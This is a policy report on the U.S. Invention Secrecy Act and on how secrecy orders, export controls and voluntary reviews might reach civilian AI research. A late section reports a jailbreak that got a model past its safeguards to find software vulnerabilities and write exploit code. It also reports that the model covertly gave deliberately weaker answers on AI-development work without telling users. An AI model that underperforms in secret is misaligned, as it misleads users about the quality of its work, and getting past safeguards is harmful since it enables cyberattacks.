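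Nobody can cite an invention that is still secret, so the three economists looked at the earlier patents that secret inventions built on. Suppose two antenna patents, A and B, have each received three citations. One inventor improves on A, and the government makes the improvement secret. Another improves on B and receives an ordinary patent. If publication helps other inventors, B should attract more new work than A from then on.

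The economists found 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. They excluded foreign owners and cases without a close match, and focused on orders that lasted more than three years. This left 505 earlier patents like A and 1,244 like B. The two groups matched in field, year and number of citations up to the date of the order.

| Average citations | Before the order | While the order lasted | From the order until five years after publication |
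|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patents behind a secret invention | 2.81 | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Earlier patents behind a public invention | 2.81 | 3.72 | 6.23 |

After adjusting for other differences between the patents, the economists put the loss at 1.35 citations while the order lasted. They divided this by the average for both groups together to get a reduction of about 40 percent. Divided by the average for the public group alone, the loss is about 36 percent. A statistical method better suited to small counts gave 29 percent, so a loss of about a third is a reasonable summary.

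The gap kept growing after the government lifted the orders. In the five years after publication, the patents behind secret inventions gained an average of 1.34 citations, while those in the comparison group gained 2.51. De Rassenfosse and colleagues concluded, as Gross did, that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing.

Two of their checks make the result more convincing. They found no significant effect from orders that lasted less than a year, as expected, since patents at the time usually took about two years to appear anyway. They also found a large loss of citations from inventors more than 1,000 kilometers away, but no significant loss from those within 500 kilometers, presumably because nearby inventors can learn about a technology in other ways and rely less on what others publish.

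The study could not include inventions that were still secret, which may well be the most sensitive ones, and much of its sample consisted of radar, explosives and other military technologies. It could not separate the effect of hiding the patent document from the effect of silencing the inventor, who might otherwise have given talks or shown the invention at trade fairs. It also could not count inventions that nobody tried to patent, though the economists found the same decline in citations from companies without defense contracts, which had less reason to hide their work from the Patent Office.

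Steven Aftergood took a more relaxed view. He told Financial Advisor, in *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*, that the inventions the government had released were "fairly mundane", and the article reported no clear evidence that the act was holding back technology. This is compatible with the citation study, because other inventors can improve on mundane inventions too, and the orders covered such a tiny fraction of American patents that even a large effect on each one could be invisible in the economy as a whole.

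A much broader program would have different effects. In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that mattered to "economic security". Businesses and lawyers' associations replied that the change would deprive inventors of technical information, stop companies from selling anything that a buyer could take apart and copy, and drive research away from the patent system.

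### Whether the secrets stayed secret

Both studies suggest that the orders kept inventions out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. Until 1945, authors used the words from secret patents no more than the others. Once the orders ended, use of those words jumped in both patent text and the books Google has scanned. Words from applications that officials had reviewed but left public showed no such jump in the books.

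This is good evidence about what the public could read, but the government was also classifying its own research during the war, so secrecy orders may explain only part of the result. The test also could not have detected a German or Soviet spy who read a secret application, since spies rarely publish what they learn.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues likewise concluded that the act achieves its aim, because secret inventions became much less visible to other inventors. But their main results, which excluded citations from foreign patents, showed only that Americans built less on technologies affected by secrecy. The act is meant to keep inventions from foreign adversaries. An adversary could have developed the same thing independently in either period, and neither study would have shown it.

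### Why compensation is hard to get

The act lets an inventor claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. A claim made while the patent is being withheld faces several obstacles:

1. The Patent Office must first have found that the invention would deserve a patent if there were no order. The Army rejected the claim over Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler because his case had not reached that stage.
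2. The inventor applies to the agency that asked for secrecy. If they cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair. An agency that values the loss at $100,000 could therefore pay $75,000 and leave the inventor to sue for the rest.
3. In court, the inventor must show a real loss and prove that the order caused it. Those were the issues before the U.S. Court of Federal Claims in *Linick v. USA* (2012).

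The third is especially difficult for a new invention. Owners usually prove what an invention is worth with sales, licenses or offers from investors, and a strict secrecy order prevents all of these. Nestor (2026), in the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, connects this to Arrow's information paradox. A buyer will not pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but once the inventor has explained it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. A patent normally solves this problem by letting the inventor explain the idea and still own it, but a secrecy order withholds the patent and forbids the explanation.

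David Pelton Moore's rocket propellant was under a secrecy order in 1956–57, when its most likely buyers were the armed services and their suppliers. To prove a loss, an inventor in Moore's position would have had to show that one of them would have bought the propellant during those months, although he could not freely offer it to them. If the services had seen it and turned it down, the government could have argued that the order caused him no loss. If they had never considered it, he would have had only his own estimate of its value.

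A secrecy order can also delay a patent for years. Alton Hornback applied for a patent on a sensor in 1986, and the Air Force had the application classified the next year. He claimed compensation in August 1987, and the Air Force refused in September 1988. The order was still in force when his case reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 1994. He eventually received his patent and sued over the government's use of the invention after the patent was issued. In April 2010 the same court ruled that the Invention Secrecy Act gave him no claim for that use, according to a summary by the law firm Finnegan.

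Large companies have had long waits too. Courthouse News reported that the government renewed a secrecy order every year until 2000 on an application that Honeywell now owns. Honeywell received the patent in 2002 and sued the government three years later. A company of that size can withstand a long delay and pay lawyers, which a private inventor often cannot do.

### How many inventors lose money

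The House Committee on Government Operations counted only 29 compensation claims between 1945 and 1980, while the armed services' patent board and its predecessor had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders since 1940. Even excluding the roughly 11,200 wartime orders, that is about one claim per thousand. The committee concluded that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

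The government has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Most orders go to its own employees and contractors, who have usually been paid for their work, which was often already classified. The Federation of American Scientists (2016), which is generally critical of secrecy, described such orders as the government "silencing itself". The mildest orders also allow some business disclosures. Gross found that wartime contractors kept patenting, which supports the government's argument that secrecy does these inventors little harm.

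That answer does not help a private inventor under a strict order. The burden falls on very few people, who did not choose to work for the government and often have no other product to sell. Compensating them generously would cost the government little.

### The Damnjanovic suit

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic applied for a patent in July 2007. At the Air Force's request, the Patent Office imposed one secrecy order in January 2009 and another in November 2013. The couple sued in May 2014. Their *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2014) asked for compensation under the act, and they also challenged the orders on constitutional grounds.

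The government asked the court to dismiss the case. On September 22, 2015, Judge Linda Parker of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan granted the request in part and denied it in part, in *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Dept. of Air Force* (2015), so part of the suit could continue. Her ruling left the Invention Secrecy Act in force. Ten weeks later the two sides settled, and the court entered a $63,000 judgment for the couple.

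The $63,000 settlement comes to about $9,000 for each year since the first order, before any legal costs. Financial Advisor called it a rare case of the government paying private inventors for a secret application, and said the suit could have become a fundamental threat to the act. The government avoided that risk for a small sum. The settlement set no precedent on whether a secrecy order violates the First Amendment or on how to value an invention that its owner may not show to anyone. In 2026 Nestor was still proposing ways for inventors to get the constitutional question before a judge, including a rule that would let them bring the claim after the government lifts the order.

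## Could secrecy orders reach civilian AI research?

The Invention Secrecy Act makes no exception for AI. A developer that applies for a patent risks a secrecy order, even if the government funded none of the research. But companies keep much of their most valuable AI work secret and publish some of the rest, and the Commissioner can't impose an order without a patent application.

### What developers patent, publish and keep secret

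An applicant for a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. This is a reasonable trade for a chip designer, whose competitors can buy the chip and take it apart anyway, but a worse one for a company that has found a better way to train a model. If the company trains the model in its own data center and sells access over the internet, customers never see how it did the training. Competitors could learn the method from a patent, and the company would have trouble finding out which of them had copied it.

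The company can instead rely on trade secrecy, which protects information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Trade secrecy is the natural protection for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because patents cover processes, machines, manufactured goods and materials, but not lists of numbers.

| AI work | Usual protection | What a secrecy order can reach |
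|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | Patents, plus trade secrets in manufacturing | The design, once someone applies for a patent |
| Products that use AI | Patents or trade secrets | The invention in the application, especially if it has a military use |
| Training methods and model architectures | Patents, trade secrets or early publication | Only methods and architectures in a patent application |
| Model weights and training data | Trade secrets, though some developers release weights | Usually nothing |
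| Published papers | None | Nothing useful, apart from unpublished details of an invention the author also tries to patent |

An order can cover more than the text of the application. According to USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, a section of the examiners' manual, it restricts disclosure of the invention "in any form", including details that the applicant has not published. Whether this would stop a company from releasing a model's weights depends on the invention. If the application describes a new architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), releasing the model would disclose the invention, because people need to know the architecture to run the weights. If it describes a cheaper way to train the model, the company could probably release the weights, because they may reveal little about the method.

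An invention does not have to be patentable to be put under a secrecy order. Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler was under an order before the examiners had decided whether to grant him a patent. This matters for AI because a mathematical formula is not patentable in itself, and a company may not know for years whether the examiners will consider its training method more than a formula. The company could be under an order during that time and have no claim to compensation if the examiners eventually reject the application.

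The number of AI patent applications is a poor guide to how much research the act could affect. The total includes medical scanners and warehouse robots as well as new ways to train large models. It also omits the latest work, because applications normally stay confidential for 18 months. A company with thousands of AI patents could still keep its best training methods out of them.

### Computing and AI on the field-of-interest lists

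The most recent edition of the field-of-interest list that outsiders can read in full is the Armed Services Patent Advisory Board's *Patent Security Category Review List* (1971). One of its six entries under "Computers" is "Computer systems with artificial intelligence capability where military use is specified". The Army Materiel Command, which supplies the Army's equipment, was the only agency to ask for these applications. The surviving copy includes amendments as late as 1994 and the AI entry is undated, so the Army may have added it after 1971.

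Four of the other five computer entries also required some military purpose, the exception being computer-aided design. The NSA's entry on cryptography was much broader, covering cryptography for "any and all data systems", generators of pseudo-random digits, and spread-spectrum radio. That included the inventions of both George Davida and Nicolai. The defense agencies wanted to see almost any new cipher, but AI only if the applicant described a military use for it.

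Mentioning the armed forces in a patent application can draw the agencies' attention, as it did for Adi Shamir and his colleagues in 1986. But leaving them out might not keep a civilian AI invention off the list, because a catch-all entry near the end covers any new method that may have a military use and has "extraordinary characteristics beyond the general state-of-the-art". NASA separately asked for robotics software and for anything else that an examiner thought had significant uses in aviation or space.

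*Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) describes a second guide for the screeners, the Militarily Critical Technologies List. Its secret version ran to about 500 pages in 1986. An unclassified version of about 100 pages gave the public a general description of the technologies that worried the Defense Department.

The Department of Defense's *Patent Security Category Review List* (2009) keeps the heading "Computers", but the department blacked out every entry beneath it. The deleted text continues onto a second page, so this part of the list had probably grown. The 1971 heading "Contracts" had become "Research Contracts and Grants", which suggests that the department now also wanted to see inventions from research it had funded through grants, as it does at many universities.

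Nestor doubts that the department needed to delete so much. Britain, which has an agreement with the United States on secret patent applications, released a similar list from 2008 with few deletions. Defenders of such deletions usually argue that an adversary could combine harmless details into a revealing picture. That is a fair reason to hide some entries, but the deletions leave an AI company unable to tell whether the government considers its field sensitive until an order arrives.

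The documents in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) archive include no secrecy order identified as one on an AI invention, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The annual statistics break down orders by type and by requesting agency, but not by technology. An order on AI might become known if it ended and the invention was patented, but many secret inventions never reach that point. The government lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018, and the Patent Office told FAS that it had no record of a patent on any of the inventions released that year. The archive also has lists of once-secret applications that became patents between 1982 and 2012, which might include early AI work.

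### A company with a cheaper training method

Suppose an American company with no government contracts finds a way to train a model for a tenth of the usual cost. Twelve employees know how it works. The company applies for a patent on March 1 and plans to present a paper in the fall.

A screener at the Patent Office reads the application. The application mentions no military use, but a foreign army short of computer chips could benefit from the method, so the screener refers it to the Defense Department. A reviewer there must decide whether disclosure would be detrimental to national security. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the department's 2010 directive on these reviews did not define "detrimental", so the reviewer has a lot of discretion.

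Until an order arrives, the act does not stop the company from publishing in the United States. The Patent Office waits at least six months after filing to publish an application under security review, but the inventor does not have to wait. If the company posted its paper in April, an order would probably come too late to achieve anything.

Suppose instead that the company waits and the order arrives in late August, about six months after the application, as it did for Nicolai and Shamir. The mildest type of order allows legitimate business disclosures, but it rests on the Defense Department's power to withhold military and space technology that requires an export license. The department cannot use that power if the export rules let the information leave the country freely. For a new civilian training method, the government might therefore have to choose between the strict general order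 and no order. The general order forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, although the USPTO often attaches a permit that relaxes this.

Under the general order, the twelve employees could still discuss the method with each other, but they would need a permit to explain it to anyone who had not known of the invention before the order. They could probably say that their new model had been cheap to train, but not explain why. They would also have to keep the code away from anyone without authorization, which could be difficult if they rented computers from another company.

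The company would have to keep the invention secret but could continue using it. It could train a model by the secret method and immediately sell access to the model. This is a big advantage over Nicolai's group, which could not sell its scrambler without letting customers take it apart.

The company would have to conceal the order from its foreign employees, as Davida had to in 1978. A foreign engineer who was not named on the application could then describe the method at a conference without willfully violating the order, because she would not know about it. The company could hold her to her ordinary confidentiality agreement, but could not tell her the real reason.

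American law lets an inventor publish first and apply for a patent up to a year later. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which took effect in 2013, weakened secrecy orders by extending this grace period to more kinds of disclosure abroad. The act also gave inventors a reason to publish early, because once they have published, someone else's later publication of the same invention no longer counts against them. But China and some European countries have much stricter rules, so a company that publishes first may lose its patent rights there.

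If the company had published before the order arrived, it could send the Patent Office a copy of the paper and argue that secrecy was futile. The argument would be strong but perhaps incomplete, because AI papers often explain the main idea and leave out the settings and code that make it work well. The order could still cover those details, so the researchers might not be allowed to answer questions about them. The defense agency might also agree to lift the order if the company deleted the sensitive passages from its application and the remaining text still explained how to make and use the invention. That would be difficult for an application about a single method.

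A rival American company that found the same method could use or publish it if it did not seek a patent. If it applied for a patent in June, it would probably receive an order too, but the first company's March application would still have priority. A laboratory in London would be freer, because the Patent Office does not send the defense agencies inventions made abroad. In 1991, however, the office assumed that an invention was foreign only if all its inventors were foreign, so a single American on the London team could have been enough for a referral.

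The first company could not sue a rival for using the method, because the company would not yet have a patent. If a rival published the method, the first company could ask the Patent Office to lift its secrecy order on the grounds that the method was already public. William Butement and his colleagues made that argument in 1949 and waited almost ten years for an answer, so the company could not count on a quick one.

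If the company decided that it would rather publish than have a patent, withdrawing its application might not free it to do so. In 1980 the Patent Office told Congress that abandoning an application does not end a secrecy order, and under the current manual orders still apply to the invention and "not just to the patent application itself". The company could argue that the act requires the Commissioner to keep the invention secret and to withhold the patent, and that if it no longer wants a patent, there is nothing left to withhold. No court has ruled on the question, and the company's officers would risk up to two years in prison by testing it. Withdrawing in April, before any order existed, would be safer, and the simplest protection would be not to apply at all.

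### The 2012 proposal on economic security

The defense agencies might have trouble showing that a cheaper training method would harm national security, but its commercial value would be much easier to show. In 2012, a House subcommittee asked the Patent Office to consider extending security screening to economically significant inventions, so that foreign companies and governments could not learn about them. In its *Notice of Request for Comments* (USPTO, 2012), the Patent Office asked whether the government should stop applications for such inventions from being published or becoming patents. It asked the public 13 questions about economic security and three about the existing system, according to a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2012).

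Besides the businesses and lawyers who feared losing technical information, groups representing research universities opposed the idea (Research Professional News, 2012). The Federation of American Scientists (2012) argued that military technologies are a reasonably well-defined group, while almost any invention could affect the economy. It also argued that a better tool already existed, because an applicant can ask the Patent Office not to publish an application before granting the patent, and the inventor usually knows better than an official whether publication would do commercial harm.

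That argument is strong for an ordinary company, which has its own reason to keep valuable methods from foreign competitors. It is weaker if the company wants to publish and the government thinks publication would harm the country as a whole. An AI developer might publish a training method to attract researchers or to encourage other companies to build on its software, even though foreign competitors would benefit too.

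The 2012 proposal did not change the test. The rules on the USPTO's website in March 2026 still allow secrecy orders only for national security. But nobody has defined what is detrimental to national security, so an official could argue that losing a lead in AI would be. Nestor notes that the government's published examples of national security threats already include AI and the theft of intellectual property. Reviewers might therefore apply some of the proposal's reasoning without Congress passing it.

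### What Congress would have to change

The act as it stands does not cover AI research that nobody tries to patent. To cover it, Congress would have to give officials a way to find out about the research and the power to keep it secret.

The Atomic Energy Act shows how the first part could work. Anyone who makes an invention useful for producing atomic energy or the materials for it, such as plutonium, must report it to the Department of Energy within 180 days of realizing it has that use. The only exception is for inventions described in a patent application within the same period. Unlike an AI company, an inventor in this field therefore cannot avoid official attention by not applying for a patent.

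A similar duty for AI would be hard to define. Nuclear law can refer to particular materials and to energy released by splitting or fusing atoms. A training method may be equally useful for a chatbot, a drug laboratory and a missile. Congress could require reports on models that need more than a certain amount of computing power, but that would be a poor way to find the invention in the example above, because it reduces the computing power a model needs.

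Congress would then have to authorize secrecy orders on inventions outside patent applications and say whom the orders bind. It would also need a new basis for compensation, because an inventor's claim now depends on whether the invention qualifies for a patent. To have much chance in court, the law would need the protections that the Justice Department described in 1978: precise standards and a prompt hearing before a judge. Without them, it would closely resemble the licensing system that Judge Patel struck down in *Bernstein*.

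Nestor suggests a smaller change. Congress could take away the right to publish first and patent later for inventions that might receive a secrecy order, if the government also published a usable list of sensitive subjects. She admits that even this would be unfair to inventors. The change would give a chip company a good reason to file before publishing, but it would not affect an AI researcher who doesn't want a patent.

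### How much the act matters for AI

The act could matter a good deal to companies that depend on patents. A small chip designer may need a patent to persuade investors that a larger competitor cannot copy its work. Under a strict order, the company may be unable to explain its product to those investors or hire engineers to finish it. The official who requests the order needs neither a judge's approval nor money from the agency's budget at that stage. One order on an important invention could also hold back others' work, as the studies of past orders found.

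Even when the government orders no secrecy, screening under the act lets defense agencies read promising private research long before the public can. If officials began to treat AI as they treated cryptography in the 1970s, they could ask the Patent Office to refer every application on training large models for screening, without any new law or public announcement. AI companies would notice only if some of them received secrecy orders.

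A large AI developer, however, can easily avoid the act. It can use a training method for years without showing it to anyone, and if it wants credit, it can publish before it files. An order on its application would not bind independent researchers who had not applied for patents, and would not stop a thief from copying the model's weights. The order might also come too late. Six months is a long time in AI research, and if several laboratories are working on the same problem, one may well publish the answer before the reviewers finish.

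The first argument is stronger for chip companies and for small firms that sell AI products with military uses, and the second is stronger for the leading AI developers. Heavier use of secrecy orders would probably widen this difference, because a company that feared an order could stop filing patent applications on its training methods. Neither the public nor the defense agencies would then read about those methods.

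## Export rules, grant conditions and voluntary review applied to AI

A company can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent, but it can't avoid export law that way. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force two commercial AI models offline for 18 days. It restricted access to the models but did not restrict research papers. Federal grant terms and voluntary reviews now mostly concern researchers' foreign ties or finished models, and rarely require anyone to submit a manuscript.

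### What the export rules leave free

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most civilian AI. As Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the "technology" they control includes any information necessary to develop or use an item that the regulations cover. Two exemptions protect most academic work:

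- Published information is outside the regulations. An author publishes something by making it available to the public without limits on passing it on, for example on a website or at an open conference. The exemption also covers a manuscript sent to foreign co-authors, editors or conference organizers, if the author intends to publish it.
- Fundamental research is exempt even before publication, provided that the researchers intend to publish the results and have not accepted restrictions on doing so.

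Under rules like these, Martin Hellman could have spoken at Cornell in 1977 without worrying about an export license. But if a university laboratory signs a contract that lets a sponsor veto its papers, the second exemption does not cover the results while the veto lasts.

Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the code as exported to Canada. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners. The company needs a license only if the regulations restrict that technology for that country, and they don't restrict most AI code. The rule matters more to companies than to universities, because a company that intends to keep a training method secret cannot call it fundamental research.

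### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. It was part of a larger rule on chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control applied to weights that met all of these conditions:

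1. Training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual calculations, including any later fine-tuning.
2. The developer had not published the weights.
3. The model had taken more operations to train than the most advanced model with published weights.
4. If the developer had started from somebody else's published weights, its own additional training exceeded 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

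An exporter needed a license to send such weights anywhere in the world, and for most countries officials would deny it by default. The control also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on certain American-controlled chips. BIS did not think any model met the conditions yet, but expected some to soon.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out that the third condition made the threshold move. A company that had trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, when the largest published model had taken 2 × 10²⁶, would have needed a license to send its weights to a customer in Brazil. If another developer then published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the control would no longer have covered the first company's weights. This was sensible, since guarding a model achieves little when anyone can download a bigger one. In the 1990s officials had refused to make a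 similar allowance for encryption software that foreigners could already get elsewhere.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Many lawyers then treated the rule as no longer in effect, but the control on model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. A new rule removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

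The new rule restricts advanced chips but not model weights. It especially restricts chips in data centers that rent computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. An exporter needs a license if it knows a data center will supply such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) noted that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data center changes how it uses them.

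BIS may lack the power to impose all of this rule. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service the EAR did not cover, and it had supported a bill to extend the law to remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questioned whether BIS could impose the whole rule without it. The rule limits who can rent the hardware for large experiments, but even if courts uphold it, an American researcher can still publish the results.

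### The Fable 5 order

The AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It supplied Mythos 5, the same model with certain safeguards removed, to a smaller group of users. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

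*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explained that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, but never so broadly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

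The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. With it, researchers at Amazon had made Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, considered the jailbreak much more serious. He said officials had resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

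Gizmodo reported that the letter cited an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use" and did not mention cybersecurity. The regulation on military-intelligence end use concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that Anthropic probably did not export anything when a foreigner asked Fable 5 a question and received an answer. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and users never saw the model's weights, design or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

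The department's best reply is that access can gradually transfer some of a model's abilities through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. But an engineer can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough effort, and the EAR still do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weak basis for barring all foreigners from any use of the model.

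The department had a stronger case for controlling the weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense. A control on weights would not affect customers, who never receive them, but would affect foreign employees who work with them. Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. For these employees, the order came close to restricting research.

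Tech Policy Press reported that in late June the department dropped the license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and access began to return the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity.

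The department reserved the right to impose the controls again. Spencer Fane found in the department's letter no criteria for doing so and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The Ninth Circuit had criticized the encryption licensing rules for similar faults in *Bernstein*. A software company sued over the Fable order on June 23, but the government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

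### Testing the rules on a paper and on open weights

If a university group posts a paper about a cheaper way to train models, it needs no license and has no duty to ask for permission beforehand, because the EAR do not apply to published information. BIS could not impose a license requirement by letter either, because the paper is outside its regulations. Weights that a developer has already put online for anyone to copy are also outside the regulations, and even the Diffusion Rule exempted them.

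The rules are hardest to apply when a company has announced that it will publish its model's weights next week. Because the weights are still unpublished, the EAR cover them, and BIS could send a letter requiring a license before any foreigner receives them. The company could argue that publication will take the weights outside the regulations. The government could answer that the weights are already controlled and that posting them online would export them.

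The company seems to have the better argument, because Commerce exempts published material from its export rules and has not excluded model weights from that exemption. It excluded encryption software in 1996, when it wanted to treat posting such software online as an export, and in 2020 it excluded computer files that let a machine produce a gun. But violating a license requirement can be a crime, and few companies would test the argument by publishing.

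The company might also have less constitutional protection than a cryptographer. Courts that treated source code as speech emphasized that programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so a judge might compare them to object code, on which the *Bernstein* majority expressed no opinion. A paper explaining how the company trained the model would have much stronger protection.

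### Directive 189 and today's research grants

President Reagan's 1985 directive still appears to govern federally funded research. The Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, and the Defense Department did so in 2010. Legal commentary on the 2026 AI measures mentions no change to it. An agency that wants to control the results of fundamental university research must therefore still classify them, unless a statute gives it another power.

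Congress has added security conditions to research grants by statute, but these mainly concern researchers and their foreign connections. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires applicants to take security training and excludes members of "malign" scientist-recruitment programs run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Applicants must also disclose their other positions and funding. These terms apply to AI as well as other sciences. Scientists can lose a grant under them, but they don't have to show the government their manuscripts, which Leonard Adleman's 1980 grant required for potentially classifiable results.

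In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would examine some proposals for foreseeable national security applications and undisclosed foreign ties. It began with quantum technology and planned to extend the checks to other important technologies, including AI. The House Committee on Government Operations had worried in 1980 about the NSF weighing the security implications of proposals. The NSF may have good reasons for the checks, but scientists who change their proposals to avoid them leave no evidence of what they would otherwise have studied.

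Defense Department contracts can be stricter. If the department decides that a project is not fundamental research, it can require the contractor to get approval before releasing unclassified results. A university that accepts this condition loses the export exemption for the work, so it may need licenses for foreign students to work on any part that uses controlled technology.

### Government testing before release

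Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, printed in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary system by August 1. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* described how it would work:

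1. Officials use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licensing system. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the disclaimer covers publishing models as well as developing them.

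Government testing had begun before this order. Anthropic said that American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The Commerce Department still stopped the model three days after launch, so cooperation gave Anthropic little protection. Cooperation may have helped later, when the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

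OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved customers after the government asked it to. The company was formally free to refuse, but the recent Fable order gave it reason to doubt that the government would accept a refusal.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29 Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as help with chemical weapons, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board supervise all of this.

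Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarized its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe the tests.

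The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about early February 2027. Crowell & Moring described the force as a coordinating body and mentioned no power to approve models or papers.

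### What developers hold back themselves

Developers also restrict their models without an official request. From April 2026 Anthropic limited its first Mythos model to organizations that manage critical infrastructure, under a program called Project Glasswing. When it released Fable 5 to the public, it added filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, and it told users when this happened.

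According to AI Central's *Grounded*, Fable 5 treated work on developing advanced language models differently from other subjects. When it detected such work, it deliberately gave a weaker answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. AI researchers found the restriction within hours, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called it "appalling". Anthropic apologized within two days and promised to tell users whenever it applied the restriction, but did not remove it.

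These restrictions can hinder research. A scientist who studies how models write attack code may be unable to use the best model, and for a few days in June an AI researcher using Fable 5 could not tell whether a poor answer was the model's best. But the scientist is still free to publish whatever he finds and can try another company's model. The First Amendment gives him no claim against the developer, because it restrains only the government.

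### Comparing the new reviews with the 1981 system

| System | Who submits what | Who decides | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 review of cryptography papers | An author sends the NSA a manuscript | The author and the journal | No penalty, though Pierce reported threats to enforce export law if cooperation was poor |
| June 2026 executive order | A developer gives officials early access to a model | The developer | No penalty in the order, but Commerce can still use export controls |
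| September 2026 accord | A company opens its safety controls to an outside evaluator and reports to its own board | The company | No legal penalty |
| Developers' own limits | A customer seeks access to a restricted model | The developer | The customer uses a weaker or rival model |

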